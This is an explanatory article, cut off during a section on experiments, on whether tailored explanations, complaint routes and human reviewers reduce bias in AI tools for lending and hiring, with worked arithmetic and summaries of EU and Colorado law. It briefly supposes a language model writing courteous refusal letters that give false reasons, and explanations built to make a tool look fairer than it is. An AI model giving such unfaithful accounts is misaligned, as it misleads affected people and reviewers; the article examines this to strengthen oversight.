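# Tailored explanations, user feedback and human oversight as safeguards against bias in AI tools

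## What explanations, feedback and human oversight are meant to prevent

Organisations use explanations, user feedback and human oversight as safeguards when AI tools help make decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them, whom to interview or which benefit claims to investigate. An explanation gives the people concerned some account of why the tool produced its output. Feedback covers complaints, appeals and reports of faults. Oversight lets a human overrule the tool. Lawmakers and companies hope that each safeguard will catch unfair or unsafe outputs that the developers missed, and laws in Europe and the United States now contain versions of all three.

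Whether these safeguards work depends on which outcome researchers measure. People may feel that they were treated fairly, which researchers call perceived fairness. They may notice that a tool is biased. Or the decisions themselves, such as who gets a loan or a job, may become fairer. Perceived fairness can differ from the fairness of the decisions, so evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

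### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €8,000. A credit agency computes a score, the bank's software combines the score with her application and recommends a refusal, and a loan officer confirms it. She is the affected person, the person the decision concerns. The loan officer is the reviewer, someone who sees an AI recommendation and can accept or override it.

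A bank writes to a woman that an automated score played a part in its decision. It gives two main reasons, her short time in her current job and a gap in her employment record. Both are true, and the gap is the two years she spent at home with a child. The letter might be enough for her to see that something is wrong, or the reasons might look like ordinary banking practice.

Suppose she writes back. If she asks the bank to reconsider her own case, that is an appeal. She might also write that the system seems to penalise mothers, which is a user report: a message that a system behaved harmfully, whether or not anyone reopens a decision. (Someone who flags a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is sending a user report too, and there is usually no decision to reopen.)

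Her appeal goes to a second loan officer, who can overturn the refusal. This officer might read the file, see that she repaid two earlier loans on time, and grant the new one, or might glance at the score and confirm the refusal.

Even when these safeguards correct a decision about one woman with a career gap, the software will still make the same recommendation about the next. Bias is mostly a pattern across many decisions, so safeguards that correct one decision at a time are poorly matched to it. Nearly every provision below has this problem.

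### What counts as bias

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as sex or race, called protected attributes. A tool with the crudest kind of bias uses the attribute directly, for instance by subtracting points from women, but few lenders would do that. Far more often, bias comes through a proxy, an input that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one. Employment gaps are a proxy for sex because more women than men interrupt paid work to care for children. Deleting the column for sex doesn't prevent this bias, because software trained on old repayment records can learn to weigh gaps heavily without that column.

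Whether the refused applicant is a victim of bias depends on the notion of fairness. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study of oversight in European AI law, distinguishes individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, under which demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. A man with the same two-year gap might also be refused, so the bank could pass a test of individual fairness. It could still fail a test of group fairness on the same data, because fewer men have such gaps.

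The simplest group measure is the parity ratio, which is one group's acceptance rate divided by that of the group with the higher rate. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If the bank accepts 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. The commonly used four-fifths rule, from 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Under that rule, 0.67 is a warning but not a finding of discrimination. The rule was written for hiring, so in lending it is only a rule of thumb.

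The other main measure, the error-rate gap, is the difference between groups in how often the tool rejects qualified people or accepts unqualified ones. If the bank turns away 30% of the women who would have repaid and 10% of the men who would have repaid, the gap is 20 percentage points. The bank has to estimate these rejection rates because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

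The error-rate gap and the parity ratio can conflict even when everyone means well. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men would repay. A lender with perfect foresight accepts only those 100 people. It makes no errors, so its error-rate gap is zero, but its parity ratio, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, is 0.67. To raise the ratio to 0.8, it must either accept eight women who will default or turn away ten men who would have repaid. Either choice creates an error-rate gap.

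A tool with the same error rates for two groups can still accept them at different rates. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, *t* for the share of qualified people whom the tool accepts, and *f* for the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The group's acceptance rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the two acceptance rates differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*t* − *f*). That difference is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the tool can't tell qualified from unqualified people at all. So anyone who promises to "remove bias" has to choose a measure, and the choice depends partly on whether the difference in *p* results from past unfairness.

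A lender can't compute a parity ratio by ethnic origin without knowing its applicants' ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as a special category of data with tight limits on use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, widened an exception to these limits. The Act's new Article 4a lets organisations that build or use AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deletion afterwards. For organisations that only use a high-risk system, the article permits this processing but expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

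### The explanation, and what has to go right

Two kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. For example, an employment gap might lower a loan applicant's score by 40 points, while her income raises it by 15. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome, such as that she would have received the loan with 18 more months in her current job. This is closer to advice than to the diagnosis a feature attribution offers. Neither example explicitly mentions the applicant's sex.

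Either kind of explanation can be faithful or unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually caused the output, and it has little to do with how convincing the explanation sounds. For example, a bank could use a language model to write its refusal letters, and the letters could be courteous and clear but give the wrong reasons for the refusals.

An organisation tailors an explanation when it adapts the content, wording or form to the reader's role, knowledge or situation. Different kinds of tailoring carry quite different risks.

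Tailoring explanations by role means giving people the information they need for their part in the process. The AI Act already does this. Under Article 14, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, reviewers must be able to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. The affected person has a narrower right, set out on the Commission's *Article 86* page, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender might therefore give its loan officers a table of the model's known weaknesses and send applicants a letter explaining the decision.

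Tailoring an explanation to the reader's knowledge is meant to keep the content and change the difficulty, for example by replacing a table of attributions with two plain sentences. But shortening can remove important information. If the employment gap ranks fourth among the inputs and the short version lists only three, the reader loses the only clue to a possible bias.

Tailoring by personal characteristics adapts the explanation to the reader's age, sex, language, disability or personality. Some of this is clearly good, such as a version that works with a blind applicant's screen reader. But an organisation that words its reasons differently for women and men, or softens them for readers it predicts will complain, has added a second system, alongside the AI tool, that can treat groups unequally.

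The standard argument for explanations is that consumers can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions without insight into why an algorithm made them. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, makes this argument in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It treats explanation as a means to an end, so an explanation helps only if every step between receiving it and correcting the decision also works.

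1. The explanation is faithful. If the gap cost her the loan and the letter blames her income, every later step starts from a falsehood.
2. The reader understands it.
3. The reader notices the bias. This is harder than it sounds, because an employment gap looks like a respectable reason to refuse credit. To see a proxy in it, the applicant has to know that gaps are commoner among women, and suspect that the tool weighs them more heavily than they deserve.
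4. The reader acts on it. The affected person appeals or complains, and the reviewer overrides.
5. The reader acts in the right cases. A loan officer who grows suspicious of all refusals, and reverses sound ones as readily as biased ones, has added noise and nothing else. The ability that matters is discernment: overriding wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to hold than any single step in it. For illustration, if each of the five steps held four times in five, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). This is a reason to distrust a study that tests only whether readers understood an explanation and then draws conclusions about fairness.

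### Complaints, appeals and reports

For feedback to work, the affected person first has to learn that the outcome was bad for her and that a tool contributed to it, which is one reason laws on feedback tend to come with laws on notice. She then has to suspect a fault, find a channel for reporting it and decide that doing so is worth her time. Her message has to contain enough detail for a stranger to work out what went wrong, and it has to reach someone who has the power to act and who finds the right fault. An appeal succeeds when someone corrects the decision about her, but a user report succeeds only when someone changes the system, so that people who never wrote in also benefit.

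The effect of complaints depends as much on who makes them as on how many people do. The bank in the earlier example accepts 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. If 10 of the refused women and 20 of the refused men appeal, and half of each group win, the bank then accepts 45 women and 70 men, and its parity ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.64. Even if every successful appeal was deserved, the appeals procedure made the group difference worse because more men used it.

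The law's complaint routes sit at different points on the fork. Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products comply with EU rules. A consumer group could therefore complain about a scoring tool on behalf of nobody in particular. The authority has to take such complaints into account in its surveillance work. Nothing in the article obliges it, or the bank, to reopen the loan decision. In practice this is a user report addressed to a regulator. (For AI systems that the EU's own institutions run, the complaint goes to the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, which has a form for it.)

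The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) offers something closer to an appeal. A person who gets an adverse outcome may ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and may request a human review. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could correct a wrong date in her employment record, but if the dates are right and the problem is how much weight the tool gives them, she has to rely on the human review.

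### The reviewer who can overrule

Corrêa and colleagues found three arguments in the literature for why a human overseer should make AI decisions fairer. The overseer can catch bias and error, can be held to account, which software can't because it has no legal personality, and can bring empathy. Their example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns about a learning disability or caring duties at home, and extends a deadline where a grading system would have applied the rule. It is useful to separate these arguments because a bank can provide accountability by writing an officer's name on the file while approving exactly the same people as before.

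The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) makes a related distinction between "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, terms that policy documents use almost interchangeably. Oversight is meaningful if the human is actively involved in a way that improves decisions and isn't there as a formality. It is effective if the involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. An auditor can check much of whether oversight is meaningful from an organisation chart and a training record, but needs outcome data to check whether it is effective. For oversight to be effective against bias, roughly the following conditions have to hold.

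1. The case reaches a reviewer before the output takes effect. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over the odd cases by itself; even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the decision to a person.
2. The reviewer has something to judge by other than the recommendation, and time to use it.
3. The reviewer recognises that the recommendation is wrong. The characteristic failure here is over-reliance, meaning acceptance of AI recommendations that are wrong, and the habit behind it goes by the name of automation bias.
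4. The reviewer has the authority to override, and the nerve. As the EDPS points out, an operator may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, or may feel too ignorant to argue with it.
5. The reviewer overrides with discernment, and doesn't replace the tool's bias with a personal one.

People who oversee an algorithm can lack any authority to change how it is used. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

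Lawmakers have addressed some of these links and missed others. As written, Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is more demanding than Article 14 of the AI Act. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have access to the principal factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". These requirements cover the second and fourth links well and partly cover the third. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. On over-reliance, it requires that they be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency, but people can be aware of it and still over-rely on the system. This matters because oversight often fails in tests.

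Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly delivers on the three arguments. They note that it splits oversight duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, sets no rules for oversight at the organisational level, and does not specify how long oversight should last. They also list over-reliance as a side-effect of explainability, which means that one safeguard may weaken another.

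### Which legal duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The European Union postponed most of these duties days before they were due to start.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
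|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems must allow people to understand, override and stop them | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may complain of an infringement to a market surveillance authority | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but depends on a classification that starts on 2 December 2027 |
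| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions; a right to human intervention and to contest the decision | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit | Applies |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, data correction, human review | Covers decisions from 1 January 2027 |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment didn't change Article 86, so on its face the right to an explanation has existed since August. But that right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those that now start in December 2027. The right therefore probably doesn't cover any decisions until then, though one could argue that the list in Annex III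 is enough for it to apply now. Article 85 has a milder version of this problem, since people can already submit complaints but nobody can infringe a duty that hasn't begun.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, a further limit that may matter more in the long run. A bank that installs its scoring software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could stay outside these rules indefinitely. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

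So in December 2026 a refused borrower in the EU relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. Where a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having a human click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, about a German credit agency, which held that the agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In our example, then, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the loan officer relies on the score.

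The Court addressed explanations in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula would not be enough. It suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. In the terms used above, the ruling covers faithfulness and understanding, the first two links of the chain, but leaves it to the customer to notice the bias.

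American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender can't simply answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted. But the official commentary to the regulation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can just state "length of employment", which gives little help in spotting a proxy.

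Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the first comprehensive state law on the subject, but it was replaced before it took effect by a law the governor signed on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mostly procedural. Organisations must give notice that they use automated technology, provide a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it after an adverse outcome, and offer the correction and review rights described earlier. Existing anti-discrimination law continues to apply.

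The review right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could weaken it considerably. Lenders needn't send a second notice if their federal credit notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct a violation, and applicants can't sue under the act. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the act is due to take effect, to adopt rules on what the notices must contain and how the review should work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date.

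## Theory: what an explanation can reveal and what an override can change

Arithmetic alone is enough to show that a faithful explanation can fail to reveal bias and that overriding a tool doesn't always make its decisions fairer.

### How software computes a feature attribution

The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An input's contribution to an applicant's score is its weight times her value minus the average value. Suppose a bank's model subtracts 2 points for each month of employment gap, and the average applicant has a gap of 4 months. A woman with a 24-month gap loses 2 × (24 − 4) = 40 points. If the model adds 3 points per €1,000 of yearly income and she earns €5,000 more than average, her income adds 15 points. If the average score is 600 and she is average in everything else, her score is 600 − 40 + 15 = 575.

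The contribution depends on whose average the bank uses. If it compares her only with other women, whose average gap is 7 months, her gap counts for 34 points against her, although neither the model nor her score has changed. Both figures are faithful to the model, but they don't show whether a penalty of 2 points a month is reasonable, because that depends on how people with gaps repay. A man with the same gap would get the same figures if the bank compared him with the same groups.

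In most modern models, the effect of one input depends on the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) extended the linear calculation to such models with a method called SHAP. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. An input's effect can depend on when it is added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

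For example, suppose a model subtracts 20 points only from people who have both an employment gap and a new job, and both are rare. If SHAP adds the gap first, the score barely changes, and adding the new job then lowers it by about 20 points. In the opposite order, adding the gap causes the drop. SHAP averages the two orders, so it assigns about −10 to each. An applicant who reads "employment gap: −10" might think she would have scored 10 points more without the gap, when she would have scored 20 more.

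The averaging rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive method of this kind has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the actual prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. They also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, belong to the same family. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The three properties guarantee that contributions are assigned consistently, but a badly discriminatory model can have attributions that satisfy all of them.

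### A tool with no access to sex

Suppose a hiring tool doesn't receive applicants' sex. It accepts 60% of applicants from mixed colleges and 20% of applicants from women's colleges. All the men and 60% of the women attended mixed colleges, and the other 40% of women attended women's colleges. So the tool accepts 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of women and 60% of men. The parity ratio is 0.73, below the four-fifths mark.

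If equal numbers of men and women apply, the average acceptance rate is 52%. Attributions would show that attending a women's college lowered an applicant's chances by 32 percentage points and that attending a mixed college raised them by 8 points, without listing sex as a factor.

The bias does show up if someone combines the explanations. The average contribution of college is +8 points for men and 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 32 = −8 points for women. This 16-point difference is the whole gap between 60% and 44%. An auditor with a thousand attributions and the applicants' sex could find this in an afternoon, and might find hints of it in user reports if enough people wrote in, but a rejected applicant has only her own letter. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a similar audit, which relates all the inputs to the protected attribute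 instead of looking only at that attribute's own contribution.

Whether sex has a contribution of its own depends on how the calculation treats correlations between inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP through conditional expectations, which account for these correlations, so sex can have a contribution even though the tool never uses it. Learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected acceptance rate from 52% to 44% if the auditor doesn't yet know her college, and changes nothing if the auditor does. The average over the two orders is −4 points. But conditional expectations are hard to compute, so software often assumes that the inputs are independent, which makes the contribution of sex zero. A company could defend zero because the tool doesn't read sex, or −4 because sex helps predict the result, which is a concern if the company also chooses what goes in the letter.

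Attendance at a women's college is an unusually obvious proxy for sex. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that combinations of inputs, such as a person's browsing history, can also reveal sex. If fifty inputs each carry a little of the information, each one's contribution might be too small to list in an explanation.

A tool that leaves out sex can still give a fair result. If *s* is the share of women who attended women's colleges, the parity ratio in this example is 1 − 2*s*/3. The ratio is 1 if no women attended them, 0.8 if 30% did, and 0.73 if 40% did. The same software can therefore pass the four-fifths rule in one city and fail it in another.

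Letting a model use applicants' sex can make its decisions fairer. Suppose 100 loan applicants have employment gaps. 75 are women who mostly took time off for children, and 25 are men who mostly lost their jobs. The women's risk of default is 10% and the men's is 30%. A model without access to sex gives everyone the average risk, 15%. If the bank lends only to applicants with a risk below 12%, it refuses all 100, including the 75 women who met its standard. A model that uses sex would accept the women. However, its explanations to the 25 men would list sex as a reason for refusal, which would look much worse than the explanations from the model that wrongly refused the women.

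Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a real case of this kind. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so risk scores that ignore sex overstate women's risk and can lead to harsher decisions about them. Wisconsin and other jurisdictions have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring the protected attribute can hurt both groups and the bank when an input means different things for each group. It also notes that the gap between men's and women's premiums grew after the EU required insurers to ignore sex from December 2012. Insurers may have shifted towards proxies for sex, but the wider gap doesn't prove it.

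A reviewer who takes it as a sign of fairness when sex isn't on the list, and as a sign of bias when it is, will sometimes be wrong in each case. This doesn't mean that lenders should generally use protected attributes, which the law often prohibits.

Attributions also miss bias that comes from what a model leaves out. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history so that it can refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. An attribution would list neighbourhood, but it can't list the income data that the bank chose not to use. It also wouldn't reveal a fault in the outcome the model learned to predict. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offence, a model trained on arrests will overstate Black people's risk, and even a perfectly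 faithful explanation of its scores won't reveal this.

### Two reviewers who close the same gap

The effect of overrides has to be calculated separately. Suppose 100 qualified and 100 unqualified women apply for jobs, along with the same numbers of men. The tool accepts 10 of the unqualified applicants in each group, but it accepts 70 of the qualified women and 90 of the qualified men, a gap of 20 percentage points.

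A careful reviewer finds and accepts half of the 30 qualified women whom the tool rejected. A lenient reviewer, who suspects that the tool is sexist but cannot tell which rejections are wrong, reverses half of all 120 rejections of women. Neither reviewer changes the men's results.

| | Qualified women accepted | Unqualified women accepted | Accuracy for women | Gap in qualified acceptances | Gap in unqualified acceptances |
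|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Careful reviewer | 85 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 87.5% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Lenient reviewer | 85 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 65% | 5 points | 45 points |

A study that measured only the gap in qualified acceptances would rate the two reviewers equally, although one can tell who is qualified and the other decides almost at random. Here, the gap in unqualified acceptances and the parity ratio both distinguish them. The parity ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.95 under the careful reviewer. Under the lenient reviewer it is 0.71, and men now have the lower acceptance rate.

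Researchers who pool acceptances and rejections could credit reviewers with discernment they don't have. The tool makes 40 wrong recommendations about women (30 rejections and 10 acceptances) and 160 right ones. The lenient reviewer overrides half of the wrong rejections and half of the right ones, so she isn't distinguishing between them. But when acceptances are included, she overrides 15 of the 40 wrong recommendations (38%) and 45 of the 160 right ones (28%). The rates differ because she never overrides an acceptance, and the tool's acceptances are more often right than its rejections.

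A reviewer who overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones may still not improve accuracy. If a tool is right in a share *a* of cases, she improves on it only if she overrides wrong recommendations more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as right ones. That means more than 4 times as often for a tool with 80% accuracy, and more than 19 times for one with 95%. So the more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its accuracy, even though the remaining errors may all fall on one group.

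Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how the share of recommendations a reviewer accepts limits final accuracy. If a tool is right in 7 of 10 cases and a reviewer accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If she can't tell right from wrong recommendations, the expected figure is 58%. They proved that such a reviewer can never be expected to beat a tool that does better than chance. They also found that a reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the tool errs must lower accuracy, however skilled she is. For a 90% accurate tool, that threshold is 20% of recommendations.

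An organisation therefore can't show that its oversight works by reporting how often reviewers override recommendations, or by reporting their accuracy alone. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones becomes more accurate by accepting more of them, so an explanation that only makes her defer more often can appear to have improved her judgement.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between reviewers' ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones and their readiness to call an output faulty. A lenient reviewer could have all the authority, time and nerve she needs to reject outputs and still lack the ability to spot the faulty ones. Warning reviewers about bias may change only their readiness. To improve their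 ability, an organisation has to give them better cues or remove obstacles to noticing the cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among these obstacles.

The lenient reviewer corrects 15 wrongful rejections and creates 45 wrongful acceptances, so she does more good than harm if a wrongful rejection is more than three times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. That could well be true for job interviews, where the main harm of a wrongful acceptance is a wasted hour. But then the employer should probably lower the tool's cut-off openly rather than rely on a reviewer's suspicions, because a lower cut-off would at least favour the women with the highest scores.

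Discernment doesn't guarantee a smaller gap either. If a reviewer correctly reverses 5 of the 10 wrongful rejections of men and none of the 30 wrongful rejections of women, overall accuracy improves while the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. She might do this without intending to favor men, for example if their files contain more references that she can check.

### From explanation to perception to outcome

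Reviewers usually don't know which recommendations are wrong, so something else must prompt their overrides. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) proposes that perceived fairness does. In its model, the explanation and the reviewer's own idea of fairness both affect how fair she thinks the tool's procedure is. That perception affects how readily she accepts recommendations, and her acceptances and overrides affect the error-rate gap.

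They described several connections in the model as "brittle". The tool may predict poorly, and the reviewer's own knowledge of the task may be wrong. The same tool can also be explained in many ways, and a developer can deliberately construct an explanation that makes it look fairer than it is. They therefore predicted that unwarranted trust would lead reviewers to accept recommendations they should override, and that unwarranted suspicion would lead them to override recommendations they should accept.

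The hiring tool shows how this could happen. If the explanation for a rejection lists "education", the reviewer may think that a proper criterion and confirm the decision. If it highlights the word "women's" in the name of the college, she may conclude that the tool is sexist and start to reverse its rejections of women. The tool could be identical in both cases. Because her suspicion is about the tool as a whole, she becomes like the lenient reviewer, with a reason to override more rejections but no help in choosing which ones.

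Under this model, explanations that highlight sensitive inputs can narrow the error-rate gap without improving accuracy, while explanations that look respectable can leave the gap unchanged or widen it. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment by the same researchers that supports this. Participants who thought the tool was less fair overrode it more often, but no more accurately.

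The main weakness of the pathway is that perceived fairness is a single attitude toward the tool, while the tool's errors differ from case to case. Some explanations could do better by tying the suspicion to particular cases. A counterfactual explanation might show that one applicant would have passed without the word "women's" in her CV, and that another would have failed anyway. The reviewer could then concentrate on the first applicant, knowing that the proxy affected her result but not whether she was qualified.

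### Explanations that let people check the answer

A reviewer could also use an explanation to check the recommendation directly, whatever she thinks of the tool. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve individual decisions only in this way. They set a demanding standard, complementary performance, where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone.

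Fok and Weld's central example is a maze. A person asks an AI whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This helps even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person can discard bad answers with little effort. The check works in only one direction, since a faulty path doesn't prove that no path exists. Its usefulness also depends on the question. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest and draws only the path to that exit, the person can't verify the claim from the drawing. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would make this possible.

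Feature attributions rarely permit such a check, for two reasons that Fok and Weld identify. The tool may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it refuses a reliable borrower because of an employment gap, and then the explanation gives the reviewer no reason to doubt it. Or it may be right for a bad reason, as when it marks down an applicant for her college and she is unqualified anyway. A reviewer who spots the bad reason may then reverse a correct rejection, and even if she doesn't, she has to judge the case from scratch.

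They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanations did not enable verification. In 21 of these 24, the human and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three, the pair outperformed both, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In all five results where they judged that the explanations did enable verification, the human and AI together did better than either alone.

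That split is suspiciously clean, because Fok and Weld classified explanations from published studies whose results they could already see, and "enables verification" is a flexible enough category that hindsight may have influenced their classification. The five successes also come from mazes and question answering, where someone can look up or trace the correct answer, and none involved lending, hiring or criminal justice. The table is therefore good evidence that attributions seldom help in those fields, but much weaker evidence that a verifiable explanation would help if someone could design one.

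There is reason to doubt that anyone could use an explanation to verify a prediction. Two loan applicants can have identical files, and one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation available on the day of the decision could verify either outcome. A loan officer can verify the inputs, such as the dates of an employment gap, or facts missing from the tool's data, such as two earlier loans repaid on time. An appeal is therefore more likely to improve a decision if it brings in new evidence than if a second officer rereads the same score and reasons.

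Even a verifiable explanation may do harm if it comes with the AI's recommendation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgement together reduced their accuracy when the AI was wrong. When the researchers left out the judgement, the drop wasn't statistically significant. Fok and Weld mention a similar idea, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options and the person decides.

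Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. Their argument needs a larger amendment when the aim is to find bias. Suppose a tool rejects a loan applicant because of her college, but its explanation cites two missed payments, which the officer confirms in the file. If the missed payments justify a refusal, the unfaithful explanation has helped the officer decide this case correctly. But it has also hidden the tool's use of college as a proxy, which will affect the next applicant who has no missed payments. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and allow that explanations may be more useful for audits and debugging. Bias is a pattern across decisions, so finding it is closer to an audit, and faithful explanations are essential for that.

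Their discussion of reliance suggests that knowing a tool's accuracy for each group might help a reviewer more than reasons for a single decision. They argue that a reviewer should rely on a tool when she can expect it to do better than she would, and that it is unfair to judge her by outcomes she couldn't foresee. In the hiring example, the tool is right about 90% of the men and 80% of the women, or 85% overall. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right about 84% of each group. If she knows only the overall figure, she should defer to the tool every time, and its bias against women will remain. If she knows the accuracy for each group, she has good reason to judge the women's applications herself, which would raise accuracy for them from 80% to 84%. (This leaves open whether the law lets her handle men's and women's applications differently.) An attribution for a single applicant doesn't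 contain those figures, but an employer that had collected the outcomes by sex could put them on one page.

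## Experiments on explanations given to reviewers

Several research teams have given people a biased tool, shown explanations to only some of them and compared the two groups' decisions. Most participants were members of the public paid to act as loan officers, recruiters or parole board members. Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and used simple statistical models, with coloured bars or highlighted words as explanations. A current tool that writes explanations in fluent prose could affect reviewers quite differently.

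### Whether reviewers notice the bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a bias mentioned explicitly in the explanation with one that works through a proxy. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict, with a model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real and came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added an invented sex or university to each profile. In one version of the experiment, participants and the model saw the applicant's sex, and in the other they saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In both versions, the model approved two of every five women and three of every five men, a parity ratio of 0.67.

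The 350 participants each judged ten applicants, and 206 of them also saw an explanation in the form of a feature attribution bar chart. All participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the system was fair across genders. When the system used applicants' sex, people who saw explanations rated it 0.89 points less fair than people who didn't. When it used their university, explanations did not significantly change the rating.

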